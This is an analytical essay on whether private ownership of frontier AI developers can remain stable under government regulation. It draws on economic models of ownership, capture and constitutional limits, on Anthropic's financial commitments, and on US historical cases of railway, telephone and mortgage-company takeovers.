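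The private owner puts far too much effort into finding shortcuts and only half as much as he should into improvements, while the public manager puts too little into both.

From this, Hart and colleagues conclude that private ownership is better when shortcuts do little harm, or when there are few costs to cut and public employees have weak incentives. Public ownership is better when the harm from shortcuts nearly cancels the savings and either quality improvements don't matter much or public employees have incentives about as strong as private ones.

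An immigration detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, shows how a supplier can exploit gaps in a contract. ESMOR, the company that ran it, won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract specified what types of workers to hire, but ESMOR could still hire guards who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR had also broken the contract's training requirements, and the immigration service had not done all it could to enforce them, so a better contract would not have fixed the whole problem.

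For AI, some of the conditions favour public ownership and others favour private ownership. A developer that shortens its safety tests to launch a month earlier keeps the revenue, while other people bear most of the risk, and nobody can yet write down everything a safe model must and must not do. Both problems favour public ownership. The harm could also exceed the saving, a case that Hart and colleagues leave out for simplicity. If the shortcut in the table did $50 million of harm, an official would refuse it, but the private owner would still gain $10 million.

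Innovation favours private ownership, because much of AI's value lies in improvements nobody has thought of yet, and civil servants have weaker incentives to look for them. So AI meets neither set of conditions. Hart and colleagues reach a similarly inconclusive result for schools and hospitals, where innovation matters a great deal and cost-cutting can do serious damage.

They think competition is enough to maintain quality in private schools, because parents can take their children elsewhere, but helps less with hospitals, because patients often can't tell whether a hospital skimped on their care. AI looks more like hospitals, because a customer can see whether a model's code runs but can't easily tell whether the model would help a stranger build a weapon, and has little reason to pay more for one that wouldn't.

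Hart and colleagues favour private ownership of weapons factories because innovation is enormously important there and the government can protect quality by writing performance requirements into the contract. An army can check those requirements by firing a missile at a target and seeing whether it hits. If researchers could test AI safety as reliably, the case for leaving AI developers in private hands would be much stronger.

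All of this assumes that officials want to serve the public. Hart and colleagues find that corrupt politicians privatise too much, because buyers will pay bribes for valuable contracts, while politicians who reward supporters with public jobs privatise too little.

### What AI developers can't take with them

Anthropic's share prospectus suggests how much an AI developer has at stake. The company has committed about $895 billion, almost all of it for computing power, equipment leases and data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). About $70 billion falls due within twelve months. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that the commitments run to 2045.

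Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, Zvi Mowshowitz calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so its spending commitments were not yet sunk costs. But it owes much of the promised money whatever happens. An earlier draft of the prospectus put the total at $518 billion, about 80% of which could not be cancelled or was payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). The main exception was computing from xAI, then worth up to $84.5 billion, most of which Anthropic could cancel with 90 days' notice.

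An analyst told Fortune that Google's specialised chips are harder to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's, according to UA.News's summary of the report, *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). In one $63 billion deal, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses, up to about $43 billion, if Anthropic can't pay.

These contracts put Anthropic in a different position from Vernon's mine owner, whose mine has a large surplus for the government to take. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate, roughly what it must pay on its commitments over the next twelve months. If a government took much of this revenue, the losses would fall on Broadcom, Google, Amazon and the banks. That gives Anthropic powerful allies, but it may also give officials a reason to step in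 if the company gets into trouble.

AI developers also have to keep investing. A copper mine can produce for decades, but a frontier model is soon out of date, so a government that seizes one gains less than it would from a mine and loses more by scaring off future investment. If future investment in the earlier example were worth 55 a year instead of 15, a discount factor of 0.67 would be enough to make the promise credible. This protection would weaken if officials thought they could make progress without the company. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve itself. If that succeeded, a government might think it could take the models and use them to develop better ones. If future private investment were worth only 5 a year, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.96.

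Staff are the most mobile part of a developer because they can resign without leaving the country. The Cairo Review makes this point about China, where a nationalised developer that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. The same reasoning applies in the United States, although researchers might stay out of patriotism or because rival developers were also under state control.

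Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are easy to copy. In principle a developer could send them abroad, but export controls could make that a crime, and a government could copy them for itself just as easily. Some computing is already abroad, and some could move there. But American developers could not retreat to a home country as Vernon's multinationals could, because the government they might want to escape is their own.

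### The security motive

In these models governments want money, votes or good services. The models largely leave out the wish to get a powerful technology before an enemy does, or to stop an enemy from getting it. Hart and colleagues come closest when they explain why nobody seriously proposes privatising the armed forces. A company that owned a country's nuclear weapons could withhold them in an emergency until the government paid an enormous sum. A general might try the same, but the government can dismiss a general as soon as it suspects him. It would have to wait for the company to break its contract, and by then it might be too late.

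Suppose taking control also brings the government a security benefit of 200, on top of the 110 in the earlier calculation. The discount factor needed to keep the promise then rises from 0.88 to 0.95. But if private companies would keep producing better models than a state project could, and this is worth another 25 a year to the government, the required discount factor falls to 0.89. Security concerns can therefore justify leaving the companies alone, as long as officials believe private owners will keep producing better models.

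An emergency changes this because it makes a government value the future less. A government that expects a war within months might have a discount factor of 0.5. It would then value all future private investment at 40 and taking control now at 310. Having to pay compensation awarded by a court years later would hardly affect its decision. The law is therefore likely to restrain a government least when it is most tempted to seize a company, unless judges can stop the seizure before it happens.

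The Cairo Review names four events that could push Washington towards running AI developers more directly. A model might cross a widely recognised threshold of danger, for example in hacking or biology. Officials might learn of a major advance too late to evaluate it. The armed forces might come to depend on a company's models and demand guaranteed access. Or China might make a breakthrough. These are one analyst's judgements, based on a few recent American cases. None of the four events requires the company to be profitable or to have finished investing.

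What a government asks for, and when, can show whether it wants money or security. A government that wants money will ask for taxes or shares, and has most to gain once a company has built its data centres and is earning well. One worried about security will ask for early access to models, a veto over their release and a say in who works on them, possibly while the company is still losing money.

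The Cairo Review predicts that American control will stop short of a takeover for as long as possible, because seizing a company would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and the constitution that nobody could settle quickly. It predicts that developers will come to resemble defence contractors, which are privately owned but depend on the state and give it priority in a crisis. The comparison is imperfect because defence contractors sell mostly to governments, while AI developers sell the public the same model they sell the state. Officials who decide what the armed forces need could therefore also end up deciding what everyone else may use.

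## Models of a lasting balance between companies, state and public

Regulated private ownership can last only if something restores the balance when either the companies or the government gains power. Political economists have modelled several ways this might happen, and researchers have recently built games in which AI developers, regulators and users respond to one another.

### How an elite can undo a reform

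A new law can immediately give an agency power over AI companies, but the companies keep their money, organisation and expertise. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) show in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* that such a reform gives those who lose formal power a reason to invest more in informal power, and that this investment can partly or even fully offset the reform. The elite in their model is a group of landowners facing a mass of citizens (Acemoglu, 2019, *Political Economy Lecture 9*), but the reasoning applies to any small, rich group.

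Suppose an industry gains $200 million in any year when it gets the policy it wants, which happens if its informal power at least matches the citizens' power. Citizens' power depends on how closely they pay attention. It is 20 in half of years, 60 in 30% and 120 in the remaining 20%. Each unit of informal power costs the industry $1 million a year. A reform then adds 25 to the citizens' power in every year. The industry's options, in millions of dollars a year, are as follows.

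| Share of years the industry wins | Cost before reform | Net gain before | Cost after reform | Net gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 80 | 45 | 55 |
| 80% | 60 | 100 | 85 | 75 |
| 100% | 120 | 80 | 145 | 55 |

The industry does best by winning 80% of the time, both before and after the reform, so it spends another $25 million a year and policy stays the same. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance.

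Invariance fails if something limits the industry's informal power. If the law capped the industry's political spending at $60 million, for example, the industry could win only 50% of the time after the reform. A big enough reform would also end invariance, because the industry would give up if citizens gained more than 100 units.

A captured democracy remains a democracy but chooses economic rules that favour the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson find that this can happen when political institutions are harder to change than economic ones. Suppose the industry would need 500 more units of power to abolish the reform than to influence policy. The extra power would cost as much as the industry would save in twenty years, so it leaves the reform in place and keeps influencing policy instead. Elections continue and the agency stays open, but the industry usually gets the policies it wants.

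American AI law could easily end up like this, because a statute is hard to repeal but an agency can quietly stop enforcing it. If the model is right, developers will spend more on politics after they lose a legislative fight, and enforcement will then fall short of what the statute requires.

Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the model with the American South, Latin America and Liberia. After the Civil War, freed slaves in the South gained the vote, but planters kept their land and much of their control over labour. The South is an imperfect example of captured democracy, however, because Southern states later took the vote away from most Black citizens, so formal power was easier to reverse there than the model requires.

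### Limits that citizens enforce

A constitution restrains a government only if officials would lose something by ignoring it. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. If officials expect enough people to act together against a violation, obeying the constitution's limits is in their own interest, which makes those limits self-enforcing. Such coordination is difficult because a violation rarely hurts everyone equally.

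Suppose a government can take 4 from one group and give 2 of it to another. Each group that resists loses 1, and resistance works only if both resist. The favoured group would lose its 2 and another 1 by helping the victim, so it is tempted to do nothing, and the victim can't win alone.

The same two groups will face this situation again. If they never help each other and each is equally likely to be the next victim, each loses 1 a year on average. If they always help each other, the government gains nothing from a violation and stops trying. By helping, the favoured group therefore loses 3 today but avoids an average loss of 1 in every later year. Helping is worthwhile if the group values a gain next year at least 75% as much as the same gain this year.

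If the favoured group has friends in government and expects to be the victim only one year in three, its expected gains and losses cancel out, so it has no reason to help, however patient it is. An official who wants to break the rules therefore benefits from keeping some groups confident that they are safe.

AI developers face a similar choice when the government mistreats one of them. Rivals may gain the victim's contracts and customers, and a company close to the president may not expect to be mistreated next. Favouritism is therefore more dangerous than its immediate effect on competition suggests, because it also removes the other companies' reason to defend the law.

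People also need to agree on what counts as a violation. Hadfield and Weingast argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that ordinary people can enforce rules together only if they share a standard for what deserves punishment. A statute that lists the grounds for blocking a model gives them that standard. If officials improvise instead, the public may split over whether blocking a model is an abuse of power or a sensible precaution.

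However, developers that can coordinate against an unlawful seizure can also coordinate against a lawful audit requirement. The balance therefore depends on voters and courts being willing to defend a company's rights without defending its policy preferences.

### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong and roughly balanced. They call a state that is too weak to keep order or protect rights an absent Leviathan, and one that is too strong for society to restrain a despotic Leviathan. The corridor is the space between the two, and a country stays in it only if state and society keep growing stronger together.

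In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that matches or beats 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. They say the corridor is narrow because both sides keep trying to gain power and new technology can suddenly help one of them. They think AGI could push a country out of it in either direction.

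A state could become overbearing if AI makes monitoring cheaper. Police now review camera footage after someone reports a crime, but a government could have AI watch every feed and then enforce rules that everyone breaks. In 2022 the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Few people would accept such strict enforcement against themselves.

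AGI could also replace the officials who carry out a government's orders. Human officials can use judgement, feel loyalty to the public and take personal responsibility. Bullock and colleagues expect agencies to move towards centralised systems and warn that a few people could end up making the decisions unless someone deliberately builds in wider control.

A state could become ineffective if AGI spreads faster among private groups than among government agencies. People could use it to manipulate elections, or to build financial structures and false identities that officials can't see through. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than a government could follow. The state would then lose its ability to govern and the public's belief that it should govern.

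Both mechanisms are plausible, but Bullock and colleagues don't estimate how likely either one is or how large a disturbance the corridor can withstand. The two dangers might also partly offset each other, since the same AI that can be used to hide a transaction from an agency can help the agency find it.

Companies are hard to place in the corridor model, which has only two axes, the power of the state and the power of society. A frontier AI developer is private, so it counts as part of society, and a strong developer could help society restrain the state. But regulatory capture would leave the state strong and the public weak, with the company directing the state's power, and this would look the same as despotism on the chart. The model therefore describes the danger of state control better than the danger of regulatory capture.

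*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) was the first study to plot countries' paths through the corridor. It used four language models, each of which listed a country's main events in each decade and then scored the power of the state and of society from 0 to 10. Scoring twelve countries up to 2020 cost about $15. The average scores put the United States, Britain, France and India inside the corridor and China and Iran above it, where the state dominates. Chile left the corridor after the 1973 coup and later returned. Lebanon and Somalia ended with very weak states. The models placed Zambia inside the corridor, though Songhori had expected it to have a weak state.

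Songhori compared one model's scores with V-Dem, a large database of expert ratings. For China, the society scores closely tracked the experts' ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the United States, the correlation was −0.10, mainly because the experts' rating barely changes. The comparison was much weaker for the state scores. Most countries showed little agreement in changes from one decade to the next, partly because the V-Dem measure covers only control of territory.

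Agreement with V-Dem also doesn't prove the scores are accurate, since V-Dem was probably in the models' training data. The training data covered the book too: one model's description of Britain in the 1830s included the point that Acemoglu and Robinson use the period as an example of a country in the corridor. The scores should be read as an inexpensive summary of what scholars already think. They can't show whether AI is moving the United States towards an edge of the corridor, because they stop before the current AI boom and Songhori drew the edges as an illustration.

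### If governments need their citizens less

The models so far assume that citizens have something to withhold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states have served their people partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI can do the work, generate the revenue and operate the weapons, that reason weakens, even if nobody stages a coup and no AI system rebels. Drago and Laine (2025) make a related argument in their essays on the "intelligence curse", comparing AI to oil, which often lets governments fund themselves from a single industry and neglect everyone else.

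The mechanism has some historical support. Bullock and colleagues cite Van Noort's argument that factory employment made democracy more likely by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress.

AI could have the opposite effect if it replaced enough of what citizens provide. Suppose a government would gain 30 by ignoring a limit on its power. Citizens could make it lose 100 by refusing to work, pay taxes or serve, and they have a 60% chance of acting together. The expected loss is 60, so the government obeys. If AI can replace half of what citizens provide, the expected loss falls to 30, which equals the gain, and the government no longer has a reason to obey.

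AI might also help citizens organise. If it raised their chance of acting together to 90%, the limit would hold until AI could replace two-thirds of what they provide. But if AI could replace all of it, the government would lose nothing if citizens refused to provide it, so better organisation wouldn't help.

The most persuasive reply is that people in a democracy have power that doesn't come from their work. Retired people neither work nor fight, but elected governments are careful about cutting their pensions because retired people vote. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and remained a democracy. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has shared the proceeds widely.

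These examples show that a state can need its people less in one respect without abandoning them, but not what would happen if it stopped needing their work, taxes and military service all at once. Pensioners' votes count because officials, police and soldiers would refuse to help a president who ignored an election. If AI systems did those jobs, I expect that whose orders they followed would matter more than how many jobs AI replaced.

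Bullock and colleagues expect organisations to take a long time to put new AI capabilities to use, and they note that people may keep wanting humans to make morally serious decisions. Both would give legislatures time to adapt, but legislatures would have to act while citizens still had bargaining power.

A government that collected most of its taxes from a few AI developers could gain or lose power over them. It would be afraid to harm them, but it would also have only a few companies to take over. The public could lose influence over both the government and the companies, and that loss would not determine which of the two became more powerful.

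### Games between developers, regulators and users

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) models AI regulation as a game in which users decide whether to adopt AI, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules.

If users adopt AI regardless, a developer earns 3.5 by doing the safety work, 4 by skipping it and 2.5 by skipping it under a strict regulator. Enforcement would therefore make developers comply. But the regulator earns 4 from adoption, for example through taxes on AI sales, whether or not it enforces. Enforcement only adds a cost, so the regulator does not enforce unless the government rewards it for catching offenders. Once developers comply, the regulator has no offenders to catch and loses that reward too.

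The result changes if users adopt AI only when the regulator has a reputation for being strict. A lenient regulator then earns nothing, while a strict one earns 4 minus the cost of enforcement, so the regulator will enforce if that cost is 0.5 but not if it is 5.

Users need some way to learn whether the regulator is strict. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add journalists and other commentators, who can pay to find out the truth or simply guess. The game is evolutionary, which means that players tend to copy others in the same role who are earning more. Investigating pays if

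c < p × (b + w)

Here c is the cost of investigating, p is the chance that a guess is wrong, b is the reputational reward for being right, and w is the penalty for being wrong. If p is 0.5, b is 5 and w is 1, commentators will investigate as long as c is less than 3.

If they report accurately on developers, users avoid unsafe products, so developers do the safety work and regulators stop enforcing. If they report on regulators instead, they give regulators a reason to enforce. Full cooperation is then stable as long as investigating is worthwhile, the regulator gains more from adoption than it spends on enforcement, and the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the cost of safety work.

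These results depend on users caring whether a product is safe, which is less likely when the danger is to other people. A regulator that earns more when people adopt more AI has a reason to want a reputation for strictness, but also a reason to hide bad news.

Both groups of researchers also had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the games. The results show only how those models respond to a prompt and aren't evidence of how people or agencies behave. In single-round games, making users' trust depend on the regulator's reputation led GPT-4o players to trust and comply more. It had the opposite effect on Mistral players, with users refusing AI and developers and regulators defecting. Over ten rounds, cooperation by GPT-4o's developers and regulators tended to decline, while Mistral's fell at first and then recovered.

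In the game with commentators, the simulated regulators mostly declined to enforce, but the prompt may have confused the players. The example prompt that Balabanova and colleagues print labels the choices Option A and Option B without saying what each means. It also describes the choices of the regulator, developer and user in the opposite order to the payoffs. A player that matched the first description to Option A would have misunderstood its own role.

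### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A lawmaker can regulate the company that builds a general-purpose model or the companies that adapt it for particular uses, such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule that applies only to the companies adapting the model can make the final product less safe.

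In the simplest version of their model, a developer brings a product to safety level x, and a specialist then raises it to y. Revenue equals y, because customers pay more for safer products. If the two companies split revenue equally, their profits are

Developer: y/2 − x²

Specialist: y/2 − (y − x)²

With no rule, each company contributes 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Now suppose the law requires the specialist to bring the product to at least 0.4, which is below its current level. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 even if the developer does no safety work. It therefore cuts its own contribution to zero, and the specialist does just enough to comply, leaving the product at 0.4.

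| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by cutting its contribution. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives each company a share, some weak rule of this kind backfires.

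The last row shows that a stronger rule covering both companies can make the product safer and both companies more profitable. An informal promise couldn't achieve this because, without the law, the companies couldn't rely on each other to keep it. If the developer contributed 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1, and the developer would make less profit than it did without any rule.

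This gives companies an honest reason to ask for regulation, so a developer's support for a rule isn't by itself a sign of capture. It also weakens the case for regulating only how people use AI, an approach some critics of model regulation prefer. Both conclusions depend on customers paying for safety. If they don't, the developer has little reason to invest in safety, so there is little investment for a weak rule to undo. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety perfectly and that nobody lobbies over where to set the minimum.

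### What nobody has measured

Each of these models leaves out at least one of the parties that matter here. Acemoglu and Robinson model an elite and citizens but no separate government that might seize the elite's property. Weingast models a government and citizens but no company that could capture the government. In the AI games, regulators can be lazy, but they can't take over a developer. The models also assume that the players know what they stand to gain or lose, whereas a new AI model can change within weeks how much a government values control.

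None of the models comes with estimates of the quantities that decide its result for AI:

- how much influence over policy a developer gets for another million dollars of political spending
- how likely rival developers and voters are to defend a company that the government treats unlawfully
- how much of a state's labour, revenue and military force AI could supply without citizens' cooperation
- what it costs a regulator or journalist to find out whether a frontier model is safe
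- how much more customers will pay for a safer model, especially when the danger is to other people

Without these numbers, the models can show what would make the arrangement stable or unstable, but not how likely it is to last.

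## Case histories of earlier regulated private industries

The United States has left railways, telephones, electricity, nuclear power, weapons, mortgage finance and aircraft manufacturing largely to private companies while regulating them closely. In three of these industries, the federal government later took control of the main companies, and in two it gave them back.

| Industry | Arrangement | How long it lasted | Shock | What changed | Reversed? |
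|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Private lines under a federal commission | 1887 to 1917 | War traffic on a weak network | Federal control | Yes, after 26 months |
| North-eastern railways | Private lines under the same commission | 1920 to 1976 | Bankruptcies | Federal ownership through Conrail | Yes, after 11 years |
| Telephones | Private companies under state rate regulation and a 1913 antitrust settlement | 1913 to 1918 | War and a threatened telegraph strike | Federal control, with company executives still in charge | Yes, after 12 months |
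| Telephones | Regulated private monopoly | 1919 to 1984 | Antitrust suit | Break-up into smaller private companies | Partly, through later mergers |
| Electricity | Private utilities under state commissions, alongside public power | 1907 to now | Collapse of holding companies in the Depression | Federal regulation and more public power | Partly: Congress repealed one main law in 2005 |
| Nuclear power | Private plants under an agency that also promoted them | 1954 to 1975 | Loss of trust in the agency | A separate safety regulator | No |
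| Weapons | Private companies with the state as main customer | 1940s to now | Falls in military spending, near-bankruptcy | Fewer and larger companies | No |
| Mortgage finance | Shareholder-owned companies with an implied federal guarantee | 1968 to 2008 | Housing crash | Federal control | Not by December 2026 |
| Aircraft | Federal safety approval, with many checks delegated to manufacturers | Decades, up to 2019 | Two crashes | Closer federal supervision | Partly, from 2025 |

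### Railways

For most of the nineteenth century the federal government helped railways more than it regulated them. It gave them over 130 million acres, 9.5% of the country's land, according to *Records Relating to North American Railroads* (Pfeiffer, 2001), a guide to the National Archives' holdings. Scandals ended the land grants in the early 1870s, and farmers who paid high and discriminatory freight rates organised against the companies. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). It could investigate complaints but needed a court order to make a railway obey, and the Supreme Court soon narrowed the commission's powers further.

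Historians disagree about whether the railways wanted federal regulation. Pfeiffer writes that they fought the farmers' movement and managed only to delay regulation. Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that many railway leaders welcomed a federal commission because it might stop price wars that they couldn't. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), arguing that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little. Kolko's account fits the early ICC better than the later one, because Congress let the commission set maximum rates in 1906 and in 1913 told it to value the railways' property so that it could base rates on what the lines were worth.

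By 1917 the railways were in poor shape after years of mismanagement and tight rate limits (Janson and Yoo, 2013, *The Wires Go to War*). War traffic to the Atlantic ports then nearly brought the network to a halt. President Wilson took control by a proclamation of 26 December 1917, using a power that Congress had included in an army spending act sixteen months earlier (National Archives, *Records of the United States Railroad Administration*).

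The terms of the takeover were good for the railroads' owners. Congress guaranteed them their average operating income from the previous three years, according to the encyclopedia entry *Railroad Administration*, and the government spent $1.12 billion, mostly on improvements and equipment. Many railway executives had already wanted someone to coordinate the industry. The new administration raised rates by 28%, but it also raised wages, extended the eight-hour day to all railway workers, and ran a large deficit.

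When the war ended, the railways were in no hurry to get their property back, because the government had allowed them higher rates than the ICC had. The unions were also content with federal control. Shippers, who paid the higher rates, wanted ICC regulation restored. The Senate passed a bill to merge the whole industry into one company, but the House resisted. Federal control was due to expire by law 21 months after the war, but Wilson forced a decision by announcing that he would end it on 1 March 1920.

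After two years of state control, the railways returned to their private owners, who were better protected from competition than before. Janson and Yoo explain that the Transportation Act of 1920 promised the companies a 5.5% return for two years, let them pool traffic with the ICC's approval, and let the ICC set minimum as well as maximum rates. A minimum rate protects a railway from cheaper competitors.

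The Second World War put far more traffic on the railways, but the government left them under private operation and had an Office of Defense Transportation coordinate them. So war alone doesn't explain the takeover of 1917. Pfeiffer attributes it to congestion, a shortage of freight cars and labour trouble over low wages. A government has less reason to run private companies if it can get what it needs by coordinating them, and by 1941 officials could also remember what running the railways had cost.

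### Telephones

AT&T, which owned the Bell telephone companies, lost its monopoly when competitors entered the market in 1894. Telephone connections had been growing by 6% a year and began growing by 20%. By 1907 AT&T had only about half the market, and bankers installed a new president, Theodore Vail, who began buying competitors. After removing the competition that had kept prices down, he dropped the company's opposition to regulation and accepted state control of its rates.

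The Justice Department objected to the purchases, and AT&T settled in December 1913 with the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T promised to stop buying direct competitors, sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, and let independent companies use its long-distance lines. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* argues that AT&T gave up very little. Janson and Yoo think the settlement slowed the purchases more than critics acknowledge.

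Figures in the online History of Computer Communications give some support to both sides. They suggest that the settlement worked for three years. AT&T bought about 93,000 more telephones than it sold in 1912, but only 15,000 to 22,000 more in each year from 1914 to 1916. In 1917 the figure rose to about 122,000.

Meanwhile Albert Burleson, the head of the Post Office, had wanted public ownership of the telephones since 1913, as in nearly every other major country. In the summer of 1918 he used the war to argue for it, telling Congress that spies might use the wires and that a strike might paralyse them. The House voted 222 to 4 to let President Wilson take over. Wilson had assured Congress that he would use the power only if telegraph workers went on strike. The union had already called off its strike when he signed the resolution on 16 July, but he took over the telephones six days later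 anyway.

The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so Burleson kept AT&T's managers in their jobs. In December he handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. He had expected Vail to be a selfish autocrat but came to treat him as a confidential adviser. Burleson's contract with AT&T kept the company's dividend at $8 a share and made the government responsible for any losses. He authorised an installation fee that AT&T had long wanted, raised long-distance rates by 20% after persistent lobbying by Vail, and approved 34 mergers between competing telephone companies.

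Burleson, a cabinet member, set prices and ordered competitors to plan mergers, so this was state control. It also gave AT&T, the largest company, much of what it had failed to get from its regulators. Burleson doesn't seem to have been corrupt, but he already believed in a single national network and depended on AT&T for the expertise to run one. Capture theory predicts this kind of influence over a regulator, but AT&T had it over the official who had taken control of its business.

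The rate increases came to roughly $50 million a year, although the public had expected a government that didn't need a profit to charge less. Regulators in ten states won injunctions against some of the increases. But on 2 June 1919, nearly seven months after the fighting had stopped, the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that Congress's war power overrode state control of local rates.

Political pressure did more to end federal control. By June the state regulators, the unions, the independent companies and AT&T all wanted the takeover to end. The congressman who had sponsored the original resolution said he owed the public an apology if government control meant higher rates. Congress voted to return the network, and federal control ended at midnight on 31 July 1919. The Treasury paid about $13 million to cover the companies' losses. Under the original resolution, control would have lasted until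 a peace treaty was ratified. Because the Senate later rejected the Treaty of Versailles, Burleson could have remained in charge for another two years if Congress had not acted.

Janson and Yoo conclude that governments have particular trouble running industries that need constant investment and whose technology is changing. AT&T's vice-president, who had a stake in the matter, told Congress that each new telephone required about $150 of capital and that the company had installed 168,000 in the first quarter of 1919, which comes to about $25 million in three months. Frontier AI needs much more constant investment than telephones did, and its technology is changing much faster.

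They also blame Burleson for much of AT&T's return to monopoly. The yearly figures make this less certain, because AT&T sold more telephones than it bought in both 1918 and 1919. Its heavy buying resumed in 1921, after Congress gave the ICC authority over telephone mergers, and the ICC approved 271 of the 274 acquisitions it considered up to 1934. But the totals could hide some of Burleson's influence, since two companies that swap territory can each gain a local monopoly without either growing.

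AT&T had about 80% of the market by 1934, when Congress created the Federal Communications Commission. Satkowiak, writing in the trade publication Cablefax, says the commission largely protected the monopoly. The monopoly lasted another fifty years. The Justice Department sued in 1974, AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, and the break-up took effect on 1 January 1984. The Defense Department had wanted the suit dropped because the department relied on a single national network. The antitrust suit ended the monopoly without the state taking over any part of AT&T.

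Radio, by contrast, returned to private ownership under a company that the government had helped to choose. The Navy took control of radio when the United States entered the First World War in 1917, and after the war it asked Congress to make that control permanent. Congress refused. But the Navy thought that British interests controlled American Marconi, the leading company, and wouldn't let it resume business as before. Naval officials persuaded General Electric to form the Radio Corporation of America, and American Marconi exchanged its assets for shares in the new company. Only American citizens could be directors of the new company, and foreigners could own no more than 20% of it.

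### Bankrupt railways and mortgage companies

Neither railway nor telephone owners lost their property in the First World War. Owners fare worse when their company has failed. The Penn Central, then the largest railway in the North-East, went bankrupt in 1970, and several neighbouring lines failed too. They had lost much of their business to lorries, cars and aircraft, while regulators still limited their freedom to change prices and close lines. Congress combined the failed companies into the Consolidated Rail Corporation, or Conrail, which began running trains in 1976. Congress had already moved most long-distance passenger trains, which lost money, to Amtrak, a federally funded corporation.

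Conrail recovered. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Eager Investors Buy Conrail Stock, Drive Up Price* (1987), it cut its workforce from 100,000 to 35,000, used the looser rules Congress passed in 1980, and had been profitable since that year. The Reagan administration wanted to sell it to a competitor, Norfolk Southern, for $1.2 billion. Many in Congress feared higher freight rates and layoffs and insisted on a public share sale instead. In March 1987 the government sold its 85% stake for $1.65 billion, and employees kept the other 15%.

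Taxpayers did not get back the money they had put into Conrail. The Conrail Privatization Act records that the government had spent more than $7 billion, and it set a goal of at least $2 billion from the sale and related payments. With the $200 million to $300 million in cash that Conrail had to transfer, the total came to just under $2 billion. The Act also set conditions that let the government give up control in stages. For five years Conrail had to maintain its track and invest at least $350 million a year, and for three years, with few exceptions, no one could hold more than 10% of the votes.

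Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have been under federal control much longer. The two companies buy home loans from banks, bundle them into securities and guarantee that investors will be paid. Fannie Mae became a shareholder-owned company in 1968, and Congress chartered Freddie Mac in 1970. Investors assumed the government would never let either fail, so both could borrow more cheaply than other financial companies, as the Real Estate Roundtable's *Fannie Mae Freddie Mac and the Future of Housing Finance* explains. Taxpayers carried much of the risk, though the profits went to shareholders.

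For years the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lobbied hard against tighter capital requirements, and their regulator was weak. Then house prices fell across the country. In September 2008 a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, put both companies into conservatorship, a legal status in which the agency exercises the powers of shareholders and directors. The Treasury promised to cover their losses. In return it received preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares for almost nothing. This may be the clearest case in this section of an industry's influence over its rules contributing to state control. The companies' lobbying helped leave them with too little capital to survive the housing crash, though it didn't cause the crash.

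Conservatorship was supposed to be temporary, but in 2012 the government changed the terms so that nearly all the profits went to the Treasury. By 2019 the Treasury had received about $300 billion, after putting in about $190 billion. Shareholders sued, and Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review* reports that a jury found for them and that an appeals court upheld an award of about $812 million in July 2026. That ruling came fourteen years after the change, and the award is tiny beside the profits the Treasury took, so the prospect of a similar penalty would hardly deter a government.

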